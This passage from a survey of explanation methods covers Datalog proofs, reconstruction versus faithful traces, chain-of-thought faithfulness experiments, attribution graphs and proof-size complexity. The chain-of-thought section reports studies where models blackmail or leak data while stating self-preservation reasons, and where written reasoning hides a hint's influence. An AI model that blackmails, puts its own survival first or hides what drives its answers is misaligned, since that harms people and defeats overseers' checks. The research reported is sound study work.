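Soufflé needs few extra resources because it does not record derivations. Zhao and colleagues tested it on analyses of 11 Java programs, with about 850 rules and in some cases more than 26 million derived facts. On average, the notes increased running time by 27% and memory use by 45%. Building a tree took less than a millisecond per node, and after a single run Soufflé could answer any number of questions.

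A reconstructed proof is also enough to find many errors, much as the user of the textbook's program found the faulty wiring rule. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a typo has removed a condition from a rule, so a software analysis wrongly reports that two variables may refer to the same object. The user asks for two levels of the proof, follows the suspicious branch, asks for two more levels, and finds the faulty rule.

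The user doesn't need to know whether the engine followed this proof, because any valid proof of a false conclusion will lead to at least one error. It might not lead to all of them, so after the user corrects the rule, the false conclusion could still follow from another proof with a different error.

### What a faithful proof leaves out

Some tools record the derivation. In *Declarative Debugging for Datalog with Aggregation*, Dachselt, Gerlach and colleagues build proofs in the rule engine Nemo from the rule applications that occurred during the run. In their family-tree example, b and e are step-siblings because b's parent and e's parent are partners. The program can derive that b is kin to e from a rule about siblings, or it can derive that e is kin to b and then apply a rule that kinship works both ways.

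In Dachselt and colleagues' definition, a rule applies only if its conclusion is new, so each fact has exactly one recorded proof. Which proof is recorded depends on the order in which the engine applied the rules. The proof is faithful, but a reader may think there was a reason for using one rule rather than another when there was none. The order doesn't change the final set of facts in the programs they consider. It could matter more in LAMBADA, which stops searching at a fixed depth, and in MYCIN, where it determined the questions that physicians had to answer.

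A proof also leaves out alternatives that the system dropped before it could tell whether they would work. Schlegel and Shapiro (2013), in *Inference Graphs*, describe a system that tries several ways of deriving a statement at the same time. Its inference graph is a network of statements and rules that carries out the reasoning by passing messages. In their example, *f* is true if either *d* or *e* is true. As soon as the system derives *d*, it concludes *f* and cancels its work on *e*. The statement *e* doesn't appear in the proof of *f*, and even a full record of the search would show only that the work on *e* was unfinished, which a reader could easily mistake for a failure.

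Stardog has an option that prints the named collection of data each premise came from, which helps a user judge the premise. But the proof still doesn't explain why that collection was included and others were left out.

### Conclusions from missing facts

Sometimes a proof depends on a fact that is not in the database. Bogaerts and colleagues define a trip from x to y as having "no return" if y is reachable from x but x is not reachable from y. On the three-edge map, the trip from a to c has no return, and the proof of this needs a leaf stating that there is no route from c to a.

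The *Provenance* page in the manual for Mangle, another Datalog system, describes such leaves. Mangle prints "absent" next to the missing fact and gives it a separate type, "absence leaf". Treating the fact as absent is safe inside the program because Mangle derives all the reachability facts before it applies any rule that depends on their absence, so the rules can't produce a fact that is still missing at that point.

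A statement that the program can't derive may still be true in the world. Treating every such statement as false is called the closed-world assumption, and it can lead to wrong conclusions when the database is incomplete. If someone forgot to enter the edge c-a, the proof of "no return" would be valid but its conclusion would be false. With an absence leaf, the reader at least knows where to look for such a gap.

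It doesn't explain why there is no route. Soufflé's command "explainnegation", which resembles the textbook's "whynot", lets the user investigate. If the user asks why a is not reachable from c, chooses Rule 2 and suggests b as the next stop, Soufflé can report that the edge c-b is missing and that a is not reachable from b either. Zhao and colleagues left these choices to the user because a missing fact can have infinitely many failed proofs, and the program can't determine which one the user expected to work. The result therefore shows that one attempt fails, but not that every attempt must fail.

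The method of Bogaerts and colleagues justifies a missing fact by giving one unsatisfied condition for each rule that could have derived it, with each possible choice of intermediate stop. On the three-edge map, the missing edges c-a and c-b are enough, because no edge leaves c. On their longer map, a is unreachable from e because no edge goes from d or e to a, b or c.

These justifications can be circular. Suppose the three-edge map also has edges c-d and d-c. Then a is unreachable from c because the only way out of c is to d, and a is unreachable from d because the only way out of d is back to c. This circle is a good reason for the absence, since a traveller who can only go back and forth between c and d will never get to a. A proof that a place *is* reachable could not be circular in this way.

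Bogaerts and colleagues' method also covers answer set programming, a relative of Datalog in which two rules can each depend on the absence of the other's conclusion. For example, a visitor takes the train unless she takes the bus, and takes the bus unless she takes the train. A program with these rules has two acceptable outcomes, called answer sets, one for each form of transport. In the answer set where she takes the train, the explanation is that she does not take the bus. The program gives no reason to prefer that answer set to the other.

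In *User Guided Abductive Proof Generation for Answer Set Programming Queries (Extended Version)*, Mahajan, Wong and Strecker (2022) obtain explanations from Clingo, a widely used solver, without changing it. They mechanically translate the original rules into another program that contains each rule both forwards and in reverse. The reversed rules start from the user's query and generate facts that might support it. The forward rules then check that those facts lead to the query, and the program returns the smallest set of extra facts that would be enough.

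If this program may add only edges, asking it about a route from c to a should produce the edge c-a. The answer shows what to add to the map, whereas a justification of the route's absence lists what is missing. Mahajan and colleagues can also generate the links of a justification graph to any depth, including for negated queries. A separate program generates this graph from the rules, so it is a reconstruction rather than a record of Clingo's search.

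Totals also depend on the absence of facts, though less visibly. In Mangle's manual, a program adds apple sales of 3 and 5 to get 8, and the explanation lists both sales. The total is right only if there was no third sale, just as FRANK's choice of Seychelles was right only if no smaller country was missing from its set. Dachselt and colleagues make the connection exact by treating "there is no such fact" as "the number of such facts is 0". A proof places the counted facts beneath each count, so it has nothing to place beneath a count of 0.

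### The dispute over reconstruction

For Datalog, reconstruction mainly saves memory, but Wick and Thompson defended it for expert systems as a better way to explain in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). They complained that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system more than the people who used it. They wanted a separate problem-solving process to produce the explanation, an idea they had already proposed in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989).

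*Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) distinguishes the system's "line of reasoning" from the "line of explanation", which a separate process constructs. This process takes some elements of the reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them, using other information where it helps. If the system's own method is too complicated for a user, the explanation can follow a simpler one.

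Wick's main argument is that human experts also reconstruct their explanations. They don't remember every detail of how they solved a problem, so when someone asks, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. This fits Clancey's experience with physicians, who struggled to justify rules they followed. The argument doesn't show that experts' reconstructions are accurate, and Wick suggests only that the freedom to reconstruct may partly explain why human explanations are good.

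He also expects practical benefits. Engineers could choose a reasoning method without worrying whether users would understand it. Trying to justify a rule independently might also uncover exceptions to it, much as Swartout's work on XPLAIN exposed the mistake about myxedema.

In *The GraphBRAIN Knowledge Graph Framework for XAI through Multistrategy Reasoning*, Ferilli, Bernasconi and Redavid count an explanation as true only if it reports the full sequence of steps that the system actually made. An explanation produced afterwards works back from the result to a possible cause, so it may be sensible but wrong. They argue that in some crucial situations people need the real reasoning so that they can check, improve or reject it.

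The proof through b misdescribes the run, but it is a correct proof that anyone can verify. Ferilli and colleagues' objection therefore matters little to a user who only wants to know whether c is reachable. It is a much stronger objection to the kind of reconstruction that Wick describes, because a plausible connection may not be valid. If an expert system has given bad advice, a separate program that is free to bring in textbook knowledge might make the advice look reasonable, leaving the user with neither a record of the run nor a proof of the answer.

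A valid proof is not enough to judge a system's conduct. Suppose the program used a-c, which came from a confidential map it had no permission to use. The direct proof shows the violation, but an auditor could not find it by checking the proof through b, which uses only public data.

Wick reports that the issue caused heated discussion at workshops in 1988 and 1990, and that most participants at a 1993 workshop supported treating explanation as a task in its own right. He advocated the idea but grants that "serious questions remain open". His article does not compare how well users understood or judged the two kinds of explanation.

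A system can offer both recorded derivations and reconstructed proofs. Mangle's default mode searches the finished set of facts for a proof, and its "full" mode records every derivation during the run. But in the manual's examples, the output of both modes starts with the same heading, "proof 1 of 1", so someone who receives only the printout cannot tell whether it is a record or a reconstruction.

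## Intervention experiments: whether the written steps produce the answer

A language model writes a chain of thought one word at a time, and can draw on the question, its own text so far and anything it learned in training. Unlike in LAMBADA, no program makes each step use the ones before it. The text still reads like a derivation, with intermediate results linked by words like "so" and an answer at the end, and it is easy to redraw as a graph. To find out whether a written step contributed to the answer, researchers have to interfere with the step and see whether the answer changes.

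### Drawing the graph

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, extract such graphs automatically. One model solves a problem in numbered steps, each with a sub-goal, some reasoning and a result. A second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the problem and the solution and picks, for each step, earlier results that are just enough to derive it from the problem. It does the same for the answer. These choices become the graph's arrows. If the solution has no numbered steps, the second model first divides the text into steps.

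A chain of thought about countries A and B might give this graph:

```

supported by
1  A grows by 1 million every five years.           no earlier step
2  So A will have 14 million people in 2030.        1
3  B shrinks by half a million every five years.    no earlier step
4  So B will have 13 million people in 2030.        3
5  B has a larger economy than A.                   no earlier step
Answer: yes, A will have more people than B.        2 and 4
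```

No path leads from step 5 to the answer, so Liu and colleagues would call it "off-path". Without step 5, the graph looks much like a proof tree.

The arrows from steps 2 and 4 mean that these two figures together support a "yes". Whether they do depends only on what the sentences mean. In FRANK's graph, an arrow also means that the program used one value to compute another. In this example, the model may have remembered a published forecast and settled on "yes" before it wrote step 1. Every arrow would still be right, but the steps would not have caused the answer. Conversely, step 5 supports nothing, but it might have made the model less inclined to answer "yes".

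The extraction seems fairly stable. When Liu and colleagues gave the same solutions to GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the three models' sets of arrows had an overlap score of 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 means identical. This is evidence about how models read the text, not about how the answer was produced, because the models could agree on every arrow even if the chain of thought had no effect on the answer.

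### Comparing the arrows with the model's predictions

Liu and colleagues then test whether the model relies on the steps that the arrows point from. They take earlier steps out of the model's context and measure how its predictions for the next step change. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

which is zero if the two sets of predictions, *p* and *q*, are identical. For each step they compute two distances:

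*D*₁ = KL(all earlier steps ‖ supporting steps only)

*D*₂ = KL(supporting steps only ‖ no earlier steps)

The step's unfaithfulness is *D*₁/(*D*₁ + *D*₂), the share of the model's reliance on earlier text that the arrows don't account for. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% after all five steps, 80% after steps 2 and 4 alone, and 50% with no steps. Then *D*₁ is about 0.037 and *D*₂ about 0.193, so the answer's unfaithfulness is 16%.

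To check the measure, they gave models secret information and told them not to mention it. In one condition, this was the model's own earlier answer, with a note that an expert believed it to be correct. In another, it was an outline of the model's earlier solution. The first should mainly affect the answer and the second the whole chain. These are the results for Qwen3-30B, the largest of the five models in the study, on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions about Wikipedia passages:

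| Questions | Answer, no secret | Answer, secret answer | Whole chain, no secret | Whole chain, secret outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.1% | 5.0% | 17.7% | 18.9% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 2.9% | 6.2% | 19.7% | 20.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 5.5% | 7.7% | 26.0% | 32.8% |

The scores rose where Liu and colleagues expected, although the increase in the outline score on Omni-MATH-2 is small compared with its standard errors of almost half a point. The results are less convincing for a third condition, in which the expert supposedly rejected the answer. Liu and colleagues report that both scores rose when the model changed its answer, but on MATH the whole-chain score rose only from 21.6% to 21.7%, with standard errors of around 3 points.

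Models were usually less certain of answers with high unfaithfulness (rank correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.80), but unfaithfulness had no consistent relationship with whether the answers were correct. Training had little effect on unfaithfulness. On MATH, a smaller Qwen model's unfaithfulness rose from 17.3% to 19.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on its own correct solutions. The best version of the method designed to improve faithfulness resulted in 18.3%, still higher than the original model.

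Because the score is a share, it can be low even when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are both close to zero, as they would be if the model could have answered without writing anything. A low score therefore means that whatever reliance the model has on its text is mostly on the supporting steps. The model may not have needed those steps to reach its answer.

### Editing or deleting a step

A more direct test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used this test to compare three ways of prompting a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. The first was ordinary chain of thought. In the second, the model wrote sub-questions and their answers in one continuous text. In the third, "factored decomposition", the model wrote sub-questions and then answered each one in a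 separate context, without the original question. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it would ask separately when each band formed. A final prompt then gave the model the original question and all the sub-answers.

The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four question sets. In one test, they had a model insert a mistake into a step, and the original model continued from there. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer.

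| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Loss of accuracy after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts did best on both tests of faithfulness. The model also needed more of its reasoning to settle on its final answer when the researchers cut the text short. The suggestion probably had a smaller effect because the model couldn't see it while answering the sub-questions. The suggestion could still affect the choice of sub-questions and the last step, which may explain the remaining 9.2 points.

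The method was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought, but 2.1 points more accurate than direct answers after worked examples. Sometimes the model wrote a sub-question that made no sense on its own, then repeated it instead of rewording it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, now several generations old, and didn't know whether further training would remove the trade-off.

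The middle column of the table gives a reason not to treat faithfulness as a single quantity. When the model worked through sub-questions in one context, it responded to inserted mistakes three times as often as with chain of thought, but the user's suggestion also misled it more.

Cutting the text short can also identify steps that the model writes after its answer is fixed. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares cuts at confabulated steps with cuts at matched control steps in the same response. The answer more often stayed correct, or became correct, after a cut at a confabulated step than after a cut at a control step. This suggests that the model wrote many of the confabulated steps after its answer was fixed.

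Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* that text edits can miss a step's influence for two reasons. If the model rewrites everything after the edit, it may correct the mistake or find another way to the answer. If the researchers keep the later steps, those may still contain the deleted information. In the example, deleting step 1 would probably not change the answer, because step 2 still includes the figure of 14 million.

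Li and colleagues avoid both problems by changing the model instead of the text. They briefly retrain it so that it becomes unlikely to write a particular step, then measure the change in its confidence in the answer it would have given just before that step, with no further reasoning written. For two models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, unlearning a high-scoring step changed the answer much more often than unlearning a low-scoring one. Accuracy on 25 unrelated problems was similar in both cases, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the difference. However, this method tests the computation behind a step, not whether the model later reads the words it wrote.

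### Contradicting a step

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) has an agent based on GPT-4o answer a question with written reasoning. Another model then replaces the first step with its opposite, and the agent continues from the altered text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rates the similarity of the old and new answers from 0 to 1. Khanzadeh counts a violation of faithfulness if the contradiction is strong enough and the similarity is above a threshold, but does not report the cutoff for either.

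| Questions | Mean similarity of answers | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning | 0.970 | 96% |
| General knowledge | 0.938 | 92% |
| Mathematical logic | 0.671 | 20% |

In one case, the altered first step denied that humans cause global warming, but the agent still reached almost the same answer (similarity 0.97).

The exact percentages are doubtful. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but gives the overall violation rate, 76.7%, for 30 chains of thought. The rates in the table can't all come from those 30 chains, because a rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 chains and one that rounds to 92% requires at least 12 more, for a total of 35. The contrast between mathematics and the other two categories is still large enough to take seriously.

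Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning on factual questions is "Reasoning Theater" and that the model's stored knowledge determines the answer. Stored knowledge clearly matters, but the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original position. That step is also part of the written reasoning, and the answer may well have depended on it. A model should also reject a false statement about the climate, so a high violation rate partly reflects accuracy.

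An unchanged answer shows that the step was not necessary, but not that the model ignored it. The model may have used the step in the original run and reached the same answer without it in the altered one, like the Datalog engine with the edge a-c.

### Swapping the internal state

The most demanding of these tests changes the model's internal state instead of the text. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of text as a list of numbers, called activations. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) replaced the activations at a written step with those from another run where the step had a different value. They could work out in advance what the answer should be if the model used the new value.

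Their questions are chains of lookups in an invented vocabulary, so the model can't remember the answers from training. To illustrate, suppose the prompt contains these facts:

```
The keeper of Tavo is Grunk.
The rival of Grunk is Pelli.
The rival of Mossip is Darn.
```

The researchers ask a model to name the rival of Tavo's keeper. The model writes "Step 1: Grunk" and answers Pelli, Grunk's rival. In a second run, the first fact names Mossip as the keeper, so the model writes "Step 1: Mossip". The researchers save the activations at "Mossip" and insert them at "Grunk" in the first run. If the model now answers Darn, Mossip's rival, the step's content must have influenced the answer. Any other new answer would show only that the swap had disturbed the model.

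The researchers wrote 250 questions, 50 for each length from two to six lookups. They used only those that a model first answered correctly in the required format. There were 224 of these for Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. For the larger model, swaps at layer 8 of 36 gave these results:

| Intervention | Answers that changed to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Swap at the written step | 76.9% |
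| Same activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Swap at the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Edit to the text of the step | 88.2% |

Two further controls gave the expected results. Swaps made after the model had given its answer never changed that answer. When the activations came from an unrelated question, the answer changed to that question's entity in only 1% to 15% of cases. Swaps at the written step stopped working by layer 20, presumably because the model had already passed the step's content on to later words.

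Swapping the underlying fact sets a ceiling, since the answer has to depend on that fact. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane state that the written steps reach about 96% of this ceiling, but dividing 76.9 by 83 gives 93%, which is still high. So for this model and task, most of the written steps helped to produce the answer.

In a case-by-case comparison, text editing produced the predicted answer more often than swapping did, by 11.4 percentage points. Only the text edit produced it in 111 cases, and only the swap did in 14. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness, because the model may just reread the altered transcript, and that its scores should be treated as upper bounds.

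The true overstatement may be smaller than 11.4 points, because swapping seems to miss some real dependence. Even the swap at the underlying fact worked only 83% of the time, 5 points less often than the text edit. One possible reason for the gap is that the original word is still in the text, and the layers before the swap have already processed it.

Results also varied with the model and the difficulty. For Qwen3-4B, the swap rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every length, but the gap between the two tests shrank from 20.2 points at two lookups to 6.6 at six. So text editing was most misleading on the easiest questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the swap rate was 54.8% overall and fell from 68.4% at two lookups to 29.7% at six. Its text-editing scores were 9 to 19 points higher across those lengths. In the smaller model, many steps in a long chain had little effect on the answer, even though the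 answer was correct.

Two small models from one family are too few to establish that larger models are more faithful. The task also makes the model more likely to rely on written steps, because it has no stored knowledge to use instead. Khanzadeh's science questions are near the opposite extreme, where a model can draw on much more stored knowledge. The two studies used different methods, but both are consistent with the idea that written steps matter most when a model can't produce the answer without them.

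### Edits the model would not make itself

One objection to all these tests is that they put the model in a situation it would never get into by itself. The model may ignore or correct a handwritten sentence in the middle of a chain of thought because it looks out of place. The result would then be weak evidence of how the model treats its own sentences.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this on scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences that might discourage these actions, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they had the model continue its own text many times and chose a continuation with the intended meaning.

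The first three kinds of sentence barely changed how often the model went through with the threat. The model's own continuations had much larger effects and in some cases reduced the rate to zero. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the foreign sentences had no effect even on the text right after them, compared with 11% of the model's own.

This objection weakens Khanzadeh's result in particular. GPT-4o is unlikely to begin an answer by denying the human causes of global warming, so an edit of that kind might have little effect even if the agent normally relies on its first step. Swapped activations are also unnatural, since they combine a state from one run with text from another. But a model that the swap had merely disrupted would be unlikely to give exactly the predicted answer, and the model rarely gave it when the same activations were inserted at a random position. The objection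 therefore applies much more to the cases where the answer stayed the same than to the 77% where it changed as predicted.

Macar and colleagues also found that a deleted idea often comes back a few sentences later. They therefore kept regenerating the text until the idea stayed out before measuring the effect of removing it. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed the decision to blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Because the self-preservation statements read like reasons, a graph of the text could easily include an arrow from them to the blackmail and so overstate their effect.

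Some influences on an answer have no node in the graph. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 chains of thought that ended in this answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved sentences from the start of each chain to a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the professor's answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had apparently biased many small choices. For example, with the hint, the model was 30% less likely to write "Wait", a word that often comes before a correction. A graph of such a chain might correctly show how the steps led to the answer and still be seriously incomplete, because it would omit the hint.

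### Graphs of the network's internal activity

Another approach ignores the written reasoning and graphs what happens inside the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls this an attribution graph. Each graph covers one prompt and the model's choice of one next word, or part of a word. In the paper's main example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through nodes for the first letters of these words, to the output.

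The network's neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder, a substitute for part of the network. It reproduces that part's output from a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as "say a word that starts with D".

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the words of the prompt and the possible outputs. Each arrow's weight is the amount that one node contributes to another, and a feature's input is the sum of the weights on its incoming arrows. The graph also has error nodes for everything the substitute fails to reproduce. These have no incoming arrows, so a reader can't trace back past them.

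Unlike the arrows that Liu and colleagues extract from text, these arrows are meant to show causes, but only within the substitute network. On a test with varied prompts, the best substitute for a small model chose the same next word as the original about half the time. For each graph, the researchers add the substitute's errors back in so that its output matches the original's exactly. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the two networks use the same mechanism, so they strengthen or suppress features in the original network and check whether the other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The results mostly agreed with the graphs in broad terms, with some deviations.

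Two common scores measure how much of a graph consists of errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the completeness score as the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than error nodes, and the replacement score as the share of the influence from prompt to output that passes through no error nodes. The replacement score is usually lower because a long path has more chances to include an error node. If 90% of the influence were free of errors at each link, about 66% would remain after four links.

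The best transcoder in *Cross-Layer TopK* has a completeness score of 0.90 and a replacement score of 0.62. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 0.95 and 0.8 for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but the set-ups may differ too much for a direct comparison. A high score can also be trivial. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph using all of the network's own neurons has a replacement score of 1.0 because it replaces nothing. In the practical range of 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than a selection of the network's neurons, but another did not.

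Researchers also have to cut the graphs down. The graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) include only the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. Ameisen and colleagues' pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. It keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, so it may drop many small influences like those of the professor's hint.

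The graph also leaves out part of how attention works. Attention is the mechanism by which a network moves information from one word to another, and the graph shows what information moved but not why the network moved it. "National" has almost no influence in the "DAG" graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main effect was on attention. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly says that the graphs only "partially" reveal a model's internal steps.

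A chain of thought may contain thousands of words, and each would need its own attribution graph. Researchers could instead look for one small mechanism behind an answer, but it may be hard to isolate. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a study of prompts that included a hint from a supposed authority. A monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to find a compact mechanism for the change.

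## How fast the graph grows and what it costs to shorten it

A graph of the network activity behind a single word is too big to read until researchers remove most of it. The inference graph of a program like FRANK is much easier to read node by node, but it also grows quickly. If each step splits a question into *b* sub-goals and the splitting goes *d* levels deep, the proof tree has *bᵈ* leaf lookups. With ten sub-goals per step and three levels, that is 1,000 lookups. The whole tree, including the original question and the intermediate sub-goals, has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes.

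Unused steps make the inference graph larger still. Suppose the system tries two steps for every sub-goal that it splits, and all of them work. Each of these sub-goals then leads to 20 others, so the graph has 20³ = 8,000 lookups. The number of possible proofs grows much faster. Each proof uses one of the two steps at each of 111 sub-goals, so there are 2¹¹¹ proofs, or about 2.6 × 10³³.

Some large graphs are easy to understand. To forecast which of 54 African countries will have the most people, from nine yearly figures for each, FRANK would need 486 lookups. With the question, the list of countries, the forecasts, the regressions and the comparison, the graph has 597 nodes, or about 15 pages at 40 lines a page. But FRANK does the same thing for every country, so a table with 54 rows and nine columns could show all the figures on one page. The table would be misleading only if FRANK handled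 a country differently, for example by adding up figures for its regions because the national ones were missing.

A tree grows fastest when it repeats shared facts. Suppose a colony of bacteria doubles every hour, and a program computes its size after 20 hours by adding the previous hour's figure to itself each time. A shared graph holds the starting size and one figure for each hour, 21 facts in all. A tree needs two copies of hour 19, four of hour 18 and so on, down to 1,048,576 leaves that all contain the same starting size.

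### Finding the smallest proof

When a conclusion has many proofs, the obvious remedy is to show the reader the smallest one. The difficulty of finding it is fairly well understood for description logics, the logics behind ontologies. An ontology is a formal vocabulary for a subject, with statements such as "every spaniel is a dog", from which a program called a reasoner derives others. In *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments*, Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2020) assume that the reasoner has already listed the inference steps it could use, and ask how hard it is to decide whether these steps contain a proof with at most *n* statements.

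How fast the graph grows depends on whether a statement that the proof uses twice counts once or twice. Suppose a visitor wants to show that she can enter both a museum and a gallery free. The museum is free for residents under 18, the gallery is free for students on Tuesdays, and both are free for anyone with a city pass. She is a resident, she is 17, she is a student, and it is Tuesday. She also has a pass, which follows from two more facts: she paid for it, and it hasn't expired.

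For the museum and the gallery separately, the proof from her age and residence has three statements, and the proof from the pass has four. Choosing the smaller proof for each gives seven statements in total, including the main conclusion. If she uses the pass for both, a shared graph has only six, because the pass and the two facts behind it appear once. The same proof written as a tree has nine.

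For trees, a program can find the smallest proof of each sub-goal separately and put them together. This takes only polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of possible steps. For shared graphs, the best proof of one sub-goal depends on what the rest of the proof already contains. If the visitor wanted to enter 100 places that accept various passes, she would have to find the smallest set of passes that gets her into all of them. This is a version of the "hitting set" problem, which Alrabbaa and colleagues use to prove that finding a smallest shared proof is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

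The difference mattered little in practice. Alrabbaa and colleagues ran both searches on 1,573 conclusions from real ontologies, using steps found by the reasoner ELK. Every time, the smallest tree was the smallest shared proof written out as a tree, so the easier search for the smallest tree also found the smallest shared proof. This isn't guaranteed for other ontologies.

### Depth and other recursive measures

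The fewest statements may not make the best proof, so in 2021 Alrabbaa and colleagues extended the analysis to other measures of quality. They call a measure recursive if a program can compute it from the leaves up, using only the scores of the premises at each step. Tree size and depth are both recursive:

tree size = 1 + the sum of the premises' tree sizes (a leaf has size 1)

depth = 1 + the largest of the premises' depths (a leaf has depth 0)

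They are also monotone, meaning that replacing the proof of one premise with a better one never makes the whole proof worse. Soufflé's heights are depths in this sense, and the costs in Jain and colleagues' program add up much as tree size does.

For any measure with both properties, a program can find a best proof much as a route planner finds a shortest route. It starts with the statements that need no proof. In each round, it picks the remaining statement with the lowest-scoring proof so far and treats that proof as final. Once every premise of an inference step has a final proof, the program combines those proofs into a proof of the conclusion, which it keeps if it has no better one. This takes time polynomial in the number of possible inference steps. That number is polynomial in the size of the ontology for simple description logics such as ELK's, but can be exponential for richer ones.

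| What the search minimises | Polynomially many possible steps | Exponentially many possible steps |
|---|---|---|
| Statements, each counted once | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Statements, counted at every use | P | PSPACE-complete |
| Depth | P | EXPTIME-complete |

P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Each class in the sequence NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME, NEXPTIME contains the classes before it and allows harder problems. The right-hand column assumes that the user writes the limit on size or depth in ordinary compact notation. The hardness results are worst cases for particular reasoners, so a typical question may be much easier.

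Even the best proof can be too long to be useful. Alrabbaa and colleagues cite a construction for one of the richer logics that produces, for any number *q*, an ontology of modest size from which "every A is a B" follows. Under the standard rules, every proof of that statement is more than 2*ᑫ* levels deep, which is over a million levels when *q* = 20. Such an ontology would have to be built deliberately, and proofs from real ontologies are usually of manageable size.

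Alrabbaa and colleagues consider depth important because it reflects how much of a proof a checker has to keep in memory. That is reasonable for someone working down from the conclusion, but less so for someone reading up from the facts. Adding up a 64-item bill with a running total gives a proof of depth 63, while adding the items in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, and so on gives one of depth 6. Both need 63 additions. Someone reading up through the running total has to remember one number at a time, but the shallow proof requires remembering up to six. The shallow proof is better for tracing the effect of one item, which passes through 6 sums instead of as many as 63.

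A minimal-depth proof can also be very large, because depth does not measure width. FRANK's forecast for 54 countries is no deeper than the comparison of countries A and B.

### Larger steps

Another way to shorten a proof is to make each step do more. At the extreme, a single step goes from a justification straight to the conclusion. A well-known kind of puzzle shows what can go wrong. Ada, who is married, is looking at Ben, and Ben is looking at Cleo, who is not married. Therefore, a married person is looking at an unmarried person.

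This proof has five statements and one step. It is valid, and every premise is necessary, but many readers will object that nobody said whether Ben is married. A longer proof answers them:

```
A married person is looking at an unmarried person
  STEP Ben is either married or unmarried
    If Ben is married, a married person is looking
    at an unmarried person
      STEP Ben is the married person, Cleo the unmarried one
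        Ben is looking at Cleo
        Cleo is unmarried
    If Ben is unmarried, a married person is looking
    at an unmarried person
      STEP Ada is the married person, Ben the unmarried one
        Ada is looking at Ben
        Ada is married
```

The longer proof has seven statements and three steps, and no step needs more than two premises. Its two extra statements contain the idea that a reader of the short proof has to find without help.

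A less drastic way to enlarge the steps is to remove one term at a time, which is called forgetting. From "every spaniel is a dog" and "every dog is an animal", forgetting "dog" gives "every spaniel is an animal". A program can repeat this until only the terms in the conclusion remain, and the steps form a proof. It can also remove several terms at once. Suppose that all of a member's tickets are cheap, refundable and transferable, and that anyone with a ticket of that kind gets a badge. The program can then conclude in one step that every member with a ticket gets a badge, which removes the terms "cheap", "refundable" and "transferable".

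In the 2020 tests, most forgetting proofs were about as large as ELK's smallest proofs or smaller. But ELK applies a small, fixed set of rules (seven in a simplified version), which a reader can learn and then recognise in later proofs. The forgetting proofs made with one tool, LETHE, contained 362 different patterns of inference, so a reader keeps meeting new ones. Alrabbaa and colleagues concede that the simplicity of ELK's rules was clearly an advantage in the individual examples they looked at.

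Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022) later measured this trade-off in *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*. They modified LETHE to log its own small inferences, built detailed proofs from the log, and compared them with forgetting proofs for 327 conclusions that need a richer logic than ELK's. On average, the detailed proofs were 90% larger, and their steps were 10% simpler according to a formula for estimating difficulty.

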